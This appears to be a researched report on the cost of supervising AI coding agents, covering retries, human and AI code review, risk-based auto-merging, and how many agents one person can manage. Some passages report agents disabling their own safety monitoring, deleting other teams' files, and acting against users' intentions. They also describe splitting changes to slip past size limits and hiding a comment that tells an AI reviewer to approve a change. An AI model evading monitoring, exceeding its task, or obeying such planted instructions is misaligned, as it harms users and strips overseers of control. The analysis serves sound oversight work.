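Whether retrying saves time depends on how good the agent is. Assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that repeated attempts raised the speed with GPT-5 from 1.12 to 1.39 times the expert's own speed, but lowered it with GPT-4o from 0.87 to 0.46 times.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures the computing cost of each correct result, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time, for example, needs two attempts on average. The paper compares this cost with that of hiring an expert. For difficult mathematical problems, the cost of the cheapest option roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. But the measure leaves out the time a person spends checking each attempt. At a 50% success rate, the user in the two-hour example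 spends an hour briefing and checking for every accepted result, however cheap the computing becomes.

Every retry also gives a faulty result another chance to slip through. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time and checks miss 20% of faults, retrying until something passes leaves a fault in 23% of accepted results. Doing the task by hand after the first caught failure lowers that to 12%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same problem on short programming exercises where tests decided which solutions passed. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models it could be zero if a false pass did more harm than a correct solution did good. The models tested are old, but for any model, accuracy can't rise above the share of passing solutions that are correct, even with unlimited attempts.

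Multiple attempts work best when a reliable test can choose among them, because the user then writes one brief and checks one result. Programs that verify mathematical proofs come closest to such a test. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) places software tests in between, since they check more than is possible for ordinary writing but less than a proof checker does.

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4 nano made eight attempts at each task in SWE-benchVerified. A single attempt passed 67% of the time, but only 79% of tasks had a success among the eight attempts. The agent could hardly ever do most of the remaining tasks. AI critics that chose among the attempts reached 76.4%, close to the 79% maximum. Choosing was harder in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), which used 16 attempts per task from each of two other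 models. One model's attempts included a correct solution for 51.4% of tasks, and the best AI method for picking one reached 40.6%. For the other model, the figures were 65.6% and 54.2%.

An improvement from 67% to 76.4% would make the two-hour task worth delegating by cutting the average time from 141 minutes to 109. But the failures that get through a selection process look convincing, so a person may be more likely to miss them too. If the user's miss rate rose from 20% to just over 24%, delegating would no longer save time over working by hand.

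Agents can also get help during a run. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a small AI checker that reviewed only 3.43% of an agent's steps and raised the agent's success rate from 75.47% to 77.20%, while adding 9% to the computing cost. Checking every step cost much more and brought no consistent gain. The checker saved money by reviewing only the steps where a fault was likely, as a person can when checking finished results.

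### Who pays for a missed fault

The person who decides whether to check an agent's work often doesn't bear the whole loss from a fault. If a company loses 1,200 minutes to a fault but the employee who let it through loses only 240, the employee saves time by skipping checks once the agent succeeds more than 79% of the time. The company is better off if those checks continue until the success rate reaches 97.7%.

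Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. Workers in their model do the task by hand, delegate it and check the output, or delegate it without checking, and a tiny difference in how well they check can change which option they choose. Even though nobody in the model is careless or misinformed, a more capable AI can then make some workers' output worse, because people who are bad at checking start to delegate work they used to do well themselves. One remedy Huang and colleagues examine is to reward checking directly, where the employer can observe it. They haven't tested whether real workers behave like those in the model.

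Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They expect the cost of automating work to keep falling with the price of computing, while human time limits how far the cost of checking can fall. A growing share of work would then be cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Companies would profit from using the unchecked output, while others would bear much of the risk.

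Current prices fit the first half of that argument. GPT-5 produced a GDPval deliverable for about 76 cents, while an expert's time to review it cost $86. The second half is less certain, because tests, better presentation and AI reviewers can make checking cheaper. However, Catalini and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may miss the same errors as the AI they review.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes tracking the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework as a multiple of the cost of generating the code. A team can get a low multiple by approving everything, so a low multiple isn't necessarily good. The aim should be to make checks cheaper without letting more faults through.

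### Damage outside the task

The loss L arises only when the agent fails, but an agent can also complete its task and do damage elsewhere. For example, it might fix a bug but delete another team's files along the way. Neither a higher success rate nor a more careful check of the fix prevents this damage, because the fix itself is correct.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while doing tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that incidents in which its models act against the company's intentions had begun to have "new types of real-world impact". Other companies' agents may do the same, and *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly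 acted against its user's intention. The list can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without one.

Even a small risk of outside damage can outweigh the time saved. If the damage takes up 12,000 minutes, a one in 133 chance of it adds an average of 90 minutes per task. That cancels all the time saved by delegating the two-hour task, even to an agent that always succeeds. Users can reduce this risk by limiting which files, accounts and systems the agent can change, and by keeping a record of its actions so that someone can check what it did as well as the finished result.

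## Who checks the work: people, tests and AI reviewers

In the cost model above, one user checks one result. In a software team, a colleague usually reviews the change as well. That colleague also has other people's changes to review, so the wait for a review can matter as much as the time the review takes.

### What review is for

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) lists four goals of review, based on earlier studies at Microsoft and Google: finding defects, enforcing style and conventions, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of changes to the codebase. Review also makes somebody responsible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is part of the reason why guidelines at Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, require a person to review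 every pull request.

People are not especially good at finding defects in review. In the studies Monperrus cites, most review comments concerned style, small improvements or questions about what the author meant, and reviewers rarely caught deep logic errors. An AI reviewer could therefore find more bugs than a person does, but the team could still lose much of what it used to get from review.

For decades, code review kept pace with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, as Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review*. Agents now write code far faster than anyone can read it, and engineers have little spare time to make up the difference. Developers at large companies already spent 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, according to Monperrus, while Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, puts the share they would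 ideally spend at about 7%. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026 and found that the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. The respondents had all recently commented on a change, so they probably review more than most developers.

### Review as a queue

Suppose a reviewer can read ten changes in an eight-hour day, at 48 minutes each. If 12 arrive every day, the backlog grows by two a day, and after 20 working days a new change waits behind 40 others, which take four days to read. Without more reviewers or fewer changes, the backlog and the wait will keep growing unless the reviewer cuts the time per change to 40 minutes and reads less thoroughly.

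Waits grow well before the reviewer runs out of time. In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random and some take much longer to read than others. If a reviewer can read μ changes a day and λ arrive, the average time from submission to finished review is 1/(μ − λ) days. For a reviewer who can read ten changes a day, the average is half a day when eight arrive daily, one day when nine arrive, and two days when 9.5 arrive. When reviewers are already busy, a rise of about 6% in the number of changes can double the delay.

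The actual rise has been much larger. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, and the code in each change that a person submitted roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams and followed 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose 31%.

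Human review also became less thorough at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that each reviewer there came to handle about twice as many pull requests, and that more and more human reviews were approvals without a comment. Reverted changes did not become more common, so if less thorough review did harm, the harm did not show up as more reverts.

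Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), a study of 77,949 merged pull requests by a company that sells review software, compared the same codebases over time. Silent approvals, those given without a comment, rose 8.5 percentage points between 2022 and 2026, to 62% of all approvals, after little change between 2019 and 2022. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a good small change may need no comment. But pull requests of over 1,000 lines got a quarter as much attention per line as mid-sized ones, and 509 approvals came sooner than anyone could have read the code.

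Among respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they now more often review changes less thoroughly than they want to, and 19% said they do so less often. Changes had also become harder to judge. More respondents had seen an increase than a decrease in authors who couldn't explain their own changes. Reviewers used to read a careful colleague's work more lightly, but one interviewee now checks every change as closely as an intern's, because nobody can tell how carefully the author read what the agent wrote. However, fewer pull request descriptions lacked necessary context, presumably because agents write the descriptions too.

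### Agents that review agents

Many teams already have AI do some of the reviewing, which is the obvious way to shorten the queue. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026). Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

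CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from the finding that review is the bottleneck. The answers are also opinions rather than measurements. But they fit what Meta saw in its own records, and the survey is not simply an advertisement for AI reviewers, because 38% of respondents said review had slowed since they adopted AI, while 25% said it had sped up.

People still review code alongside AI reviewers. In the same survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

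AI review seems to help with individual changes without shortening the queue. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. The interviews suggest that people turn to AI review because their queue is growing, so it may well be helping people who would otherwise be further behind. AI review also adds work, since most respondents who saw AI comments checked whether they were valid, and 56% dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones.

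### What an AI reviewer lets through

An AI reviewer saves the most time when people read only the changes it flags. Suppose agents submit 100 changes, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. The AI reviewer flags 80% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones. People then read 17 changes, eight bad and nine good. The other 83 go through unread, and 81 of them (97.6%) are good.

The example depends on the AI reviewer noticing what the writer overlooked. If both are the same model, or were trained similarly, the reviewer may misread the request in the same way as the writer. Suppose they miss so many of the same problems that the reviewer flags only 40% of the bad changes. People then read 13 changes, and 93.1% of the 87 that go through unread are good.

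The last column of the table assumes that people miss one fault in five when they read carefully.

| | Changes people read | Changes merged unread | Share of unread changes that are good | Bad changes merged in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer, people read everything | 100 | 0 | – | 2 |
| AI reviewer flags 80% of bad changes | 17 | 83 | 97.6% | 3.6 |
| AI reviewer flags 40% of bad changes | 13 | 87 | 93.1% | 6.8 |

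People would let the fewest faults through if they had time to read all 100 changes carefully, but reviewers with a full queue don't. If they hurry through all 100 and miss more than 36% of the faults, then using the better AI reviewer and having people read 17 changes carefully lets fewer faults through. With the weaker AI reviewer, this is true only if hurried readers miss more than 68%.

A team could easily mistake the weaker AI reviewer for the better one, because it sends people four fewer changes to read and the faults it misses are in code nobody looks at. Kerner reports that 74% of LeadDev's respondents always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags, but this catches only false alarms. To find missed faults, somebody has to read a random sample of the changes the reviewer passed. For every 1,000 changes submitted, reading one in ten of those passed would mean 80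 or 90 extra readings, and the sample would contain about two bad changes with the better reviewer and six with the weaker one.

Adding another AI reviewer helps if it misses different faults from the first. If a second reviewer independently flags 80% of the bad changes that the better reviewer passed, and 10% of the good ones, the share of good changes among those merged unread rises from 97.6% to 99.5%. People would then read about 27 changes instead of 17, because the second reviewer also flags some good changes. If it misses the same faults as the first, it catches none of those that remain. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst whom Kerner quotes, would not let the agent that wrote the code be its final validator.

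Anthropic has published one of the few figures on how well an AI reviewer catches real bugs. A Claude model now reviews every proposed change to the company's code before it merges. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

A third is far below the 80% in the example, but these bugs were unusually hard to catch because they had all got past the company's engineers and tests. An AI reviewer that catches a third of such bugs is clearly worth adding. The figure doesn't justify removing the engineers, because it leaves out the bugs they caught, and nobody knows how many of those the AI reviewer would have found alone. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of false alarms, so we can't tell from the figure how much reading the reviewer would save.

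### Whether people still need to read the code

Monperrus argued in June 2026 that agents had made human review redundant, and some companies already work without it. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a security software company, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". In August, *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) described teams that had kept people involved but given them less to inspect.

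Monperrus gives three reasons. First, agents can meet every goal of review at lower cost, since they can read the whole codebase, run the tests, fix what they find and explain a change to anyone who asks. Second, having people approve code that agents write is unworkable, because people can't keep up and end up approving whatever looks right and passes its tests. Third, as agents catch more faults, the ones only a human would find become too few to justify the delay of human review.

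The claim about dead ends has the best support, since uncommented approvals became more common as the number of changes rose at the company He and colleagues studied. The claim about capability is weaker because Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on agents' SWE-bench scores, even though the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the passing solutions from 2024 and 2025 models.

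Explanations on demand may not replace shared knowledge either, since somebody has to ask for them. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues hesitates to automate review because they see it as the main way to find out what is happening in the product. But human review doesn't guarantee this benefit. In the survey, 62% of respondents said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like a pass-through to the authors' language models.

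Stolze and Strässle interviewed five practitioners, who had spread the checking over three layers:

- Written specifications and instruction files tell the agent what to do before it writes any code.
- Tests and linters (programs that check code against fixed rules) block changes that break a known rule.
- People judge what nobody has managed to turn into a rule, such as whether a change fits the design of the system.

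Automated tests and linters take almost no reviewer time and apply the same standard to every change. One interviewee turns any rule that matters into a linter check, so reviewers never have to raise the same point twice. But a test can only catch a fault that somebody thought to test for. A developer in Newman and colleagues' study described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after the change had gone in.

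Stolze and Strässle's interviewees said the main reason to keep people involved is that code can look right but be hard to judge in context. One described such code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". On one project, AI-written changes piled up for months without enough review. By the time the team saw the design problems, it had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature.

This is thin evidence for layered supervision as a method. It rests on only five interviews, one of them with a co-author of the paper, and nobody measured whether the layers reduced faults. The 50-person survey behind the interviews dates from late 2025, when only 13 respondents used instruction files for their agents. The evidence does show that people who use agents every day see a need for human judgment, but one might expect experienced engineers to say that.

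The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Both accept that people can't read everything, and Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. The conclusion adds changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen, which is a large exception in a company where many requirements are unwritten.

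Monperrus is probably right about routine updates to outside libraries, mechanical clean-ups and added tests, where the goal is clear, a program can check most of the work, and the team can easily undo a mistake. Stolze and Strässle's interviewees have the better argument about database migrations and old systems full of undocumented assumptions. One of them wants to understand every statement in a migration but may not need to understand any of the code in a short-lived prototype.

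The disagreement is over ordinary features and bug fixes. Monperrus would merge most of them on an agent's approval and protect the design through separate documents and reviews. That works if somebody notices when many small changes, each acceptable, gradually move the system away from its design. Neither a person nor an agent will notice this by approving changes one at a time. The team that rebuilt its feature might have avoided doing so with either a regular look at the whole design or a slower flow of changes, but the interviews aren't enough to tell which.

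Open-source projects are short of reviewers and could gain a great deal from AI review, but anyone can send them a pull request. An attacker could hide an instruction in a code comment telling the AI reviewer to approve the change. Monperrus concedes that no complete defence against this exists, and a human reviewer isn't vulnerable to it in the same way.

### Rules that sort changes by risk

A team can set different review policies for different code. Osmani suggests basing the amount of review on how much damage a change could do, how long the code will stay in use, and how many people have to understand it. Some companies have turned judgments like these into rules for which changes can merge without a person reading them.

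Meta's system, RADAR, is the largest example with published results. Adams and colleagues describe it as a series of checks, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain code altogether, including open-source code and code covered by financial reporting law.
2. A machine-learning model ranks the change by how likely it is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live service. For AI-written changes, only the safest 20% normally qualify, or the safest 50% if they come from a source with a good record.
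3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe, and every edit must be of a safe kind, such as removing unused code or adding tests.
4. The approved change waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can still reject it.

A source here is usually a standing set of instructions for one kind of job that an agent carries out repeatedly. To qualify, a source needs 60 days without an incident, few reverted or rejected changes, and enough merged changes to judge it by. Its changes can merge this way only up to a daily limit. The default is stricter for changes that people submit, with only the safest 5% eligible, because a person's varied work doesn't provide the kind of record that an agent builds up by doing the same narrow job thousands of times.

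Ranking by risk works because incidents are concentrated in a few changes. As an example of the model's performance, Adams and colleagues say it can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so reviewers' time is much better spent on flagged changes. The other 40% of incident-causing changes would still go unflagged.

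By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and their median review time was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. The fiftyfold difference is weak evidence of how well the AI reviews, because RADAR handles changes that Meta has picked for their low risk, and these would have caused few incidents whoever reviewed them. A fair test would assign equally safe changes at random to people or to RADAR, which Meta hasn't done. But the low rate does show that Meta can pick out a large set of changes that do little harm without human review. A team needs to know that it can do the same before it skips a check.

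Smaller companies use simpler rules. Fin, which makes AI for customer service, lets its AI reviewers approve only low-risk changes of up to 150 lines. According to Fin's *Webinar Q&A*, several specialised agents read each change in parallel, and the engineers who own a part of the code write the rules for approving changes to it. People review anything the agents don't approve. Fin started with fixed rules that approved only changes such as edits to documentation and tests, and it agreed on an approach with its auditors before the AI reviewer existed. Whenever somebody edits the reviewer's instructions, Fin tests it on a set of past changes with known faults.

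A size limit is easy to enforce, and it encourages people to submit small changes, which are easier to understand and undo. But size alone is a poor measure of risk. Two lines can remove a permission check and expose every customer's data. An agent can also split a large change into ten small ones that each fall under the limit, and then nobody reads the whole change. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions, database layouts or interfaces that other teams rely on should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. CodeRabbit merges most of its own low-risk changes without a human reading them. If an engineer there ships risky changes without asking for review, a person reads all of that engineer's changes until their record improves.

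Most teams are not ready to apply such rules consistently. Only 14% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently, and 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed a closer look. 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reach production. Without that record, a team cannot tell whether its threshold for automatic approval is too loose.

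### Does each task need less attention?

The case for running many agents depends on each task needing less human attention as success rises. When an AI reviewer decides which changes people read, that attention falls much more slowly than the number of faults. In the example, people read 17 of every 100 changes when 90 were good. If the agents improve until 99 are good, the number of faults falls by 90%, but people still read about 11 changes, nearly all of them false alarms. If the better agents also produce twice as many changes, people read about 21, more than the original 17. Cutting the false alarms from 10% of good changes to 2% would reduce that to about six. At high success rates, the amount people read therefore depends mostly on how often the reviewer flags good changes.

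A higher success rate makes it safer to leave changes unread. In the two-hour example, skipping the check began to save time when 97.7% of the unread changes were good. If 90 in 100 changes are good before filtering, 97.6% of those that pass the filter are good, just short of that threshold. If 99 in 100 are good, the share rises to 99.8%, well above it.

The person who runs the agents may not be the one who saves time. Newman and colleagues' respondents found it most helpful for the author, an AI tool or both to check a change before anyone else sees it. This relieves colleagues, but when an agent writes the change, the author's check falls to the person who delegated the task. Someone who runs ten agents then has ten results to read properly before submitting them. Responsibility often falls on the same person. When agents write, review and merge a change, 48% of LeadDev's respondents hold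 whoever requested it accountable for how it behaves in production, and only 14% hold whoever approved it accountable.

Reviewers clearly give each change less attention in some places, but often for the wrong reason. Those who approve twice as many changes without comment may be responding to a long queue, and their approvals would look the same whether or not the agents had improved. Meta's automatic approvals are better evidence because they depend on the record of a change's source and the change's risk score. But they cover work that was mostly low-risk to begin with, and the new features people most want to delegate are harder to approve on such a record. Reviewers can safely give those features less attention only if somebody finds a way to check them with less effort, or collects enough evidence to show that the check can be skipped.

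## How many agents one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of agents that one person can keep usefully busy at once. The measure comes from research on people who control several robots.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, illustrate it with a simple robot that drives in whatever direction its user chooses until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The user can direct other robots while it drives. If each instruction takes 10 seconds and the robot then drives for 40, the user can keep five robots going: the one receiving an instruction and four on the move. In general:

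fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

A robot that can work unattended for longer isn't always more useful. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can go longer without instructions, though it gets no more done. A cleverer robot might work alone for a long time if its user first described its surroundings in formal logic, but writing the description could take more attention than it saved. Someone who writes a very detailed brief for an AI agent faces the same trade-off.

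### The limit on output

In the cost model's two-hour task, the user spends 10 minutes on the brief, 20 on the check and, if the agent fails, 120 on redoing the work by hand. If checks catch every fault and the agent succeeds 95% of the time, redoing the failures adds an average of six minutes, so each task takes 36 minutes of the user's attention. The user's fan-out, the number of agents they can supervise at once, is then 3.5 if each agent works alone for 90 minutes and about 14 if each works alone for eight hours.

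But at 36 minutes per task, the user can't get through more than 1.7 tasks an hour, whether four agents are running or 50.

| Success rate | Check | Attention per task | Tasks per hour | Fan-out with 90-minute runs | Fan-out with 8-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 min | 54 min | 1.1 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| 95% | 20 min | 36 min | 1.7 | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| 100% | 20 min | 30 min | 2.0 | 4.0 | 17.0 |
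| 95% | 5 min | 21 min | 2.9 | 5.3 | 23.9 |

Raising the success rate from 80% to 95% increases output by half. Raising it from 95% to 100% adds only 20%, because briefing and checking still take half an hour per task. Cutting the check to five minutes instead adds 71%. Longer runs let the user keep more agents working at once, but this doesn't increase output once the user is fully busy.

Extra agents help a user who still has time to spare. With 90-minute runs and a 95% success rate, one agent produces about 0.5 tasks an hour and three produce 1.4. A fourth takes up the rest of the user's time, so going from two agents to ten raises output by only 75%. With eight-hour runs, ten agents produce five times as much as two, because even ten leave the user with time to spare.

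Counting tasks undervalues long runs, since an agent that works for eight hours probably returns more than one that works for 90 minutes. A fairer measure is how much manual work an hour of attention replaces. For the two-hour task at 95% success, that is 3.3 hours. For a task that would take ten hours by hand, with a 20-minute brief and a 45-minute check, it is 6.3 hours at the same success rate. If the success rate on the longer task is only 80%, the figure drops to 3.2 hours, because each failure takes ten hours to redo. Delegating larger tasks therefore raises output only if checking time grows more slowly than the task and the success rate stays high, and in software, success rates fall as tasks get longer.

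### Why most people stop at a few sessions

Eight of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who described sending small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reports that most engineers at OpenAI could comfortably manage three to five sessions, and that their productivity dropped beyond that.

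The simple formula doesn't explain the drop, because in it output levels off and stays there. One likely reason for the drop is that people lose track. OpenAI's engineers forgot which session was doing what and had to jump between windows to get stalled agents moving again. *Building Symphony*, a blog post by the engineer who built OpenAI's remedy, says that even the smartest engineers lost track after hours of working on half a dozen tasks. A developer in the interviews warned that switching between features left your "brain, fried quickly", and another couldn't remember what they had told the agent in the first window by the time they got back to it.

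Running more agents can reduce output if each additional session makes it harder to remember where the others left off. If each one added a minute of reorientation to every task, the user in the example, with 90-minute runs, would finish about 1.5 tasks an hour with four agents, 1.3 with ten and 1.1 with 20. The extra minute is an assumption, and the true figure is hard to measure. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tracked the mouse movements of people supervising simulated drones. They could tell when someone had turned to a different drone, but not when that person had understood its situation again.

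Their experiment did measure how long the drones waited for help. Twelve people, most of them with military or pilot training, each supervised four drones through two half-hour missions. Drones sometimes waited because the operator was busy with another one, but most of the waiting time (63% in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one) occurred because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help.

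Cummings and Mitchell add these waits to the formula:

fan-out = unattended time / (attention time + waiting time) + 1

With the waits included, the predicted fan-out fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was smallest, 36%, for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The operators who struggled most had software that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the distraction is relevant to designing dashboards for agents, which can cause the same problem.

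In the running example, an average wait of 30 minutes per task would cut fan-out from 3.5 to 2.4. However, a coding agent can wait more safely than a drone over enemy territory. While one agent waits, its user can check another's result, and can start an extra agent to make up for the idle one. A missed request always delays its own task, but it reduces output only if the user has nothing else ready to work on or if other work depends on the answer. The developers in the interviews most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which signal that an agent can't continue without help.

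Users also have to judge how long to leave an agent alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work by itself from how long its user thinks it can, and finds that the two most common formulas overestimate fan-out because they treat these as the same quantity. Fan-out falls further below its upper limit as the user's estimate becomes less accurate. Users waste attention if they check every ten minutes on an agent that is working properly, and waste the agent's time if they leave it stuck for an hour. Both mistakes are more likely when an agent fails unpredictably, even if its average success rate is high.

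People also can't work at full capacity all day. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under the same limit, the user in the example would have 42 minutes of attention an hour, enough for 1.2 tasks, and fan-out would be about 2.5. The limit comes from vehicle control, where problems are urgent, so it may be too strict for code review.

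### What supervision consists of

The cost model includes only briefing, checking and redoing failed work. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied what else developers do. They watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on tasks from their own projects for about 40 minutes. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agents.

Park and colleagues identified seven stages from these diagrams and recordings. A developer plans the task, often revising the plan with the agent until it can serve as the agent's instructions. While the agent works, the developer either monitors it or waits, and then reviews the result. If something is wrong, the developer teaches the agent by sending a correction, or fixes the fault by hand. After sending a correction, the developer monitors or waits again, then does another review. Some developers finish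 by updating assets, such as the file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of every task.

So an ordinary task can take several reviews. If monitoring and corrections add ten minutes to the example's 36 minutes, output falls from 1.7 tasks an hour to 1.3.

Fan-out depends on developers choosing to wait for an agent instead of monitoring it. Several used the time to plan or supervise other tasks, while one said they sometimes watched YouTube. Monitoring one agent properly would take a person's full attention. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the details of an agent's work are scattered across components that can change or disappear, so they are hard to review even for someone with time to read them.

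Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions in which developers talked about supervising agents. Some developers reported that a thorough plan let them leave one agent alone while they managed other agents. In the example, ten more minutes of planning are worthwhile if they save ten minutes of checking and correction, or if they raise the success rate by more than 8.3 percentage points. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time could improve that much, but one that already succeeds 95% of the time could not, so extra planning for it would be worthwhile only if it made the result easier to check.

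The Reddit posts are testimonials, and Park and colleagues picked the discussions with the most material on supervision, but the posts do suggest where the difficulty lies. Of 1,114 excerpts from the 30 discussions coded first, 366 were about review, more than about any other stage, and only 73 were about monitoring. These counts measure what developers talk about, which may not be what takes most of their time.

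### When an agent should ask

An agent that asks its supervisor a question uses attention that another agent may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that work for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either answer may already be in the company's records, so each agent can search for it, ask the person, or continue with other parts of the task.

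Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point asking becomes a better choice than searching again. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance drops to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records.

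An agent with plenty of other work can benefit from asking early, since the person can answer while the agent keeps working. But its question may delay the answer to an agent that is completely stuck. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order. They propose a rule that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this rule reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three simpler rules.

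The simulations assume that the system is given the odds of finding each answer, and that the person's answers are always correct. They also treat every interruption as equally harmful, although an interruption probably does more harm to someone in the middle of a difficult review. The practical benefit is therefore uncertain, but the model shows that an agent that asks a sensible number of questions when it works alone may ask too many when it is one of ten.

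### An experiment with better tools

Long and colleagues tested whether a tool called ParallelPilot could make parallel agents easier to manage. It sorts a list of tickets into those that can run side by side and those that depend on each other. It also logs each session, and a card on its dashboard blinks when an agent needs an answer.

Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to parallel work, each took on two small projects with six tickets apiece. They had 20 minutes per project and used ParallelPilot for only one.

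| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Developers who finished all six tickets | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

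Throughput rose by 63%, and the developers ran about one more agent at the busiest point. They also made large gains in awareness, but a developer can know that an agent needs help without knowing what is wrong with its work. The small rise in how far they felt in control was not statistically significant, and neither their confidence in stepping in nor their trust in the output improved significantly. A group of 16 is too small to rule out a modest improvement in these measures.

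The experiment also left out most of the checking. Participants didn't have to review code or merge it, and the researchers made only a light check that each completed ticket matched a real change in the code. At 0.445 tickets a minute, a developer spends little more than two minutes on each, which is too little time for anyone to review every change carefully.

The 63% is therefore a poor guide to how much such a tool would add to accepted work. If keeping track of agents takes ten of the 46 minutes a task needs, a tool that removed all ten would raise output by 28%. The tool could still be well worth having, especially for someone who regularly loses track of their agents.

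A few participants worried that the dashboard made them less careful. One reported "not thinking as hard", and another felt inclined to keep moving instead of inspecting the work in depth. Without the dashboard, some had refreshed their memory of each task whenever they switched to it. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

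### Less work, but more demanding

Many developers find that coding agents save them work but are hard to supervise. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and half reported both.

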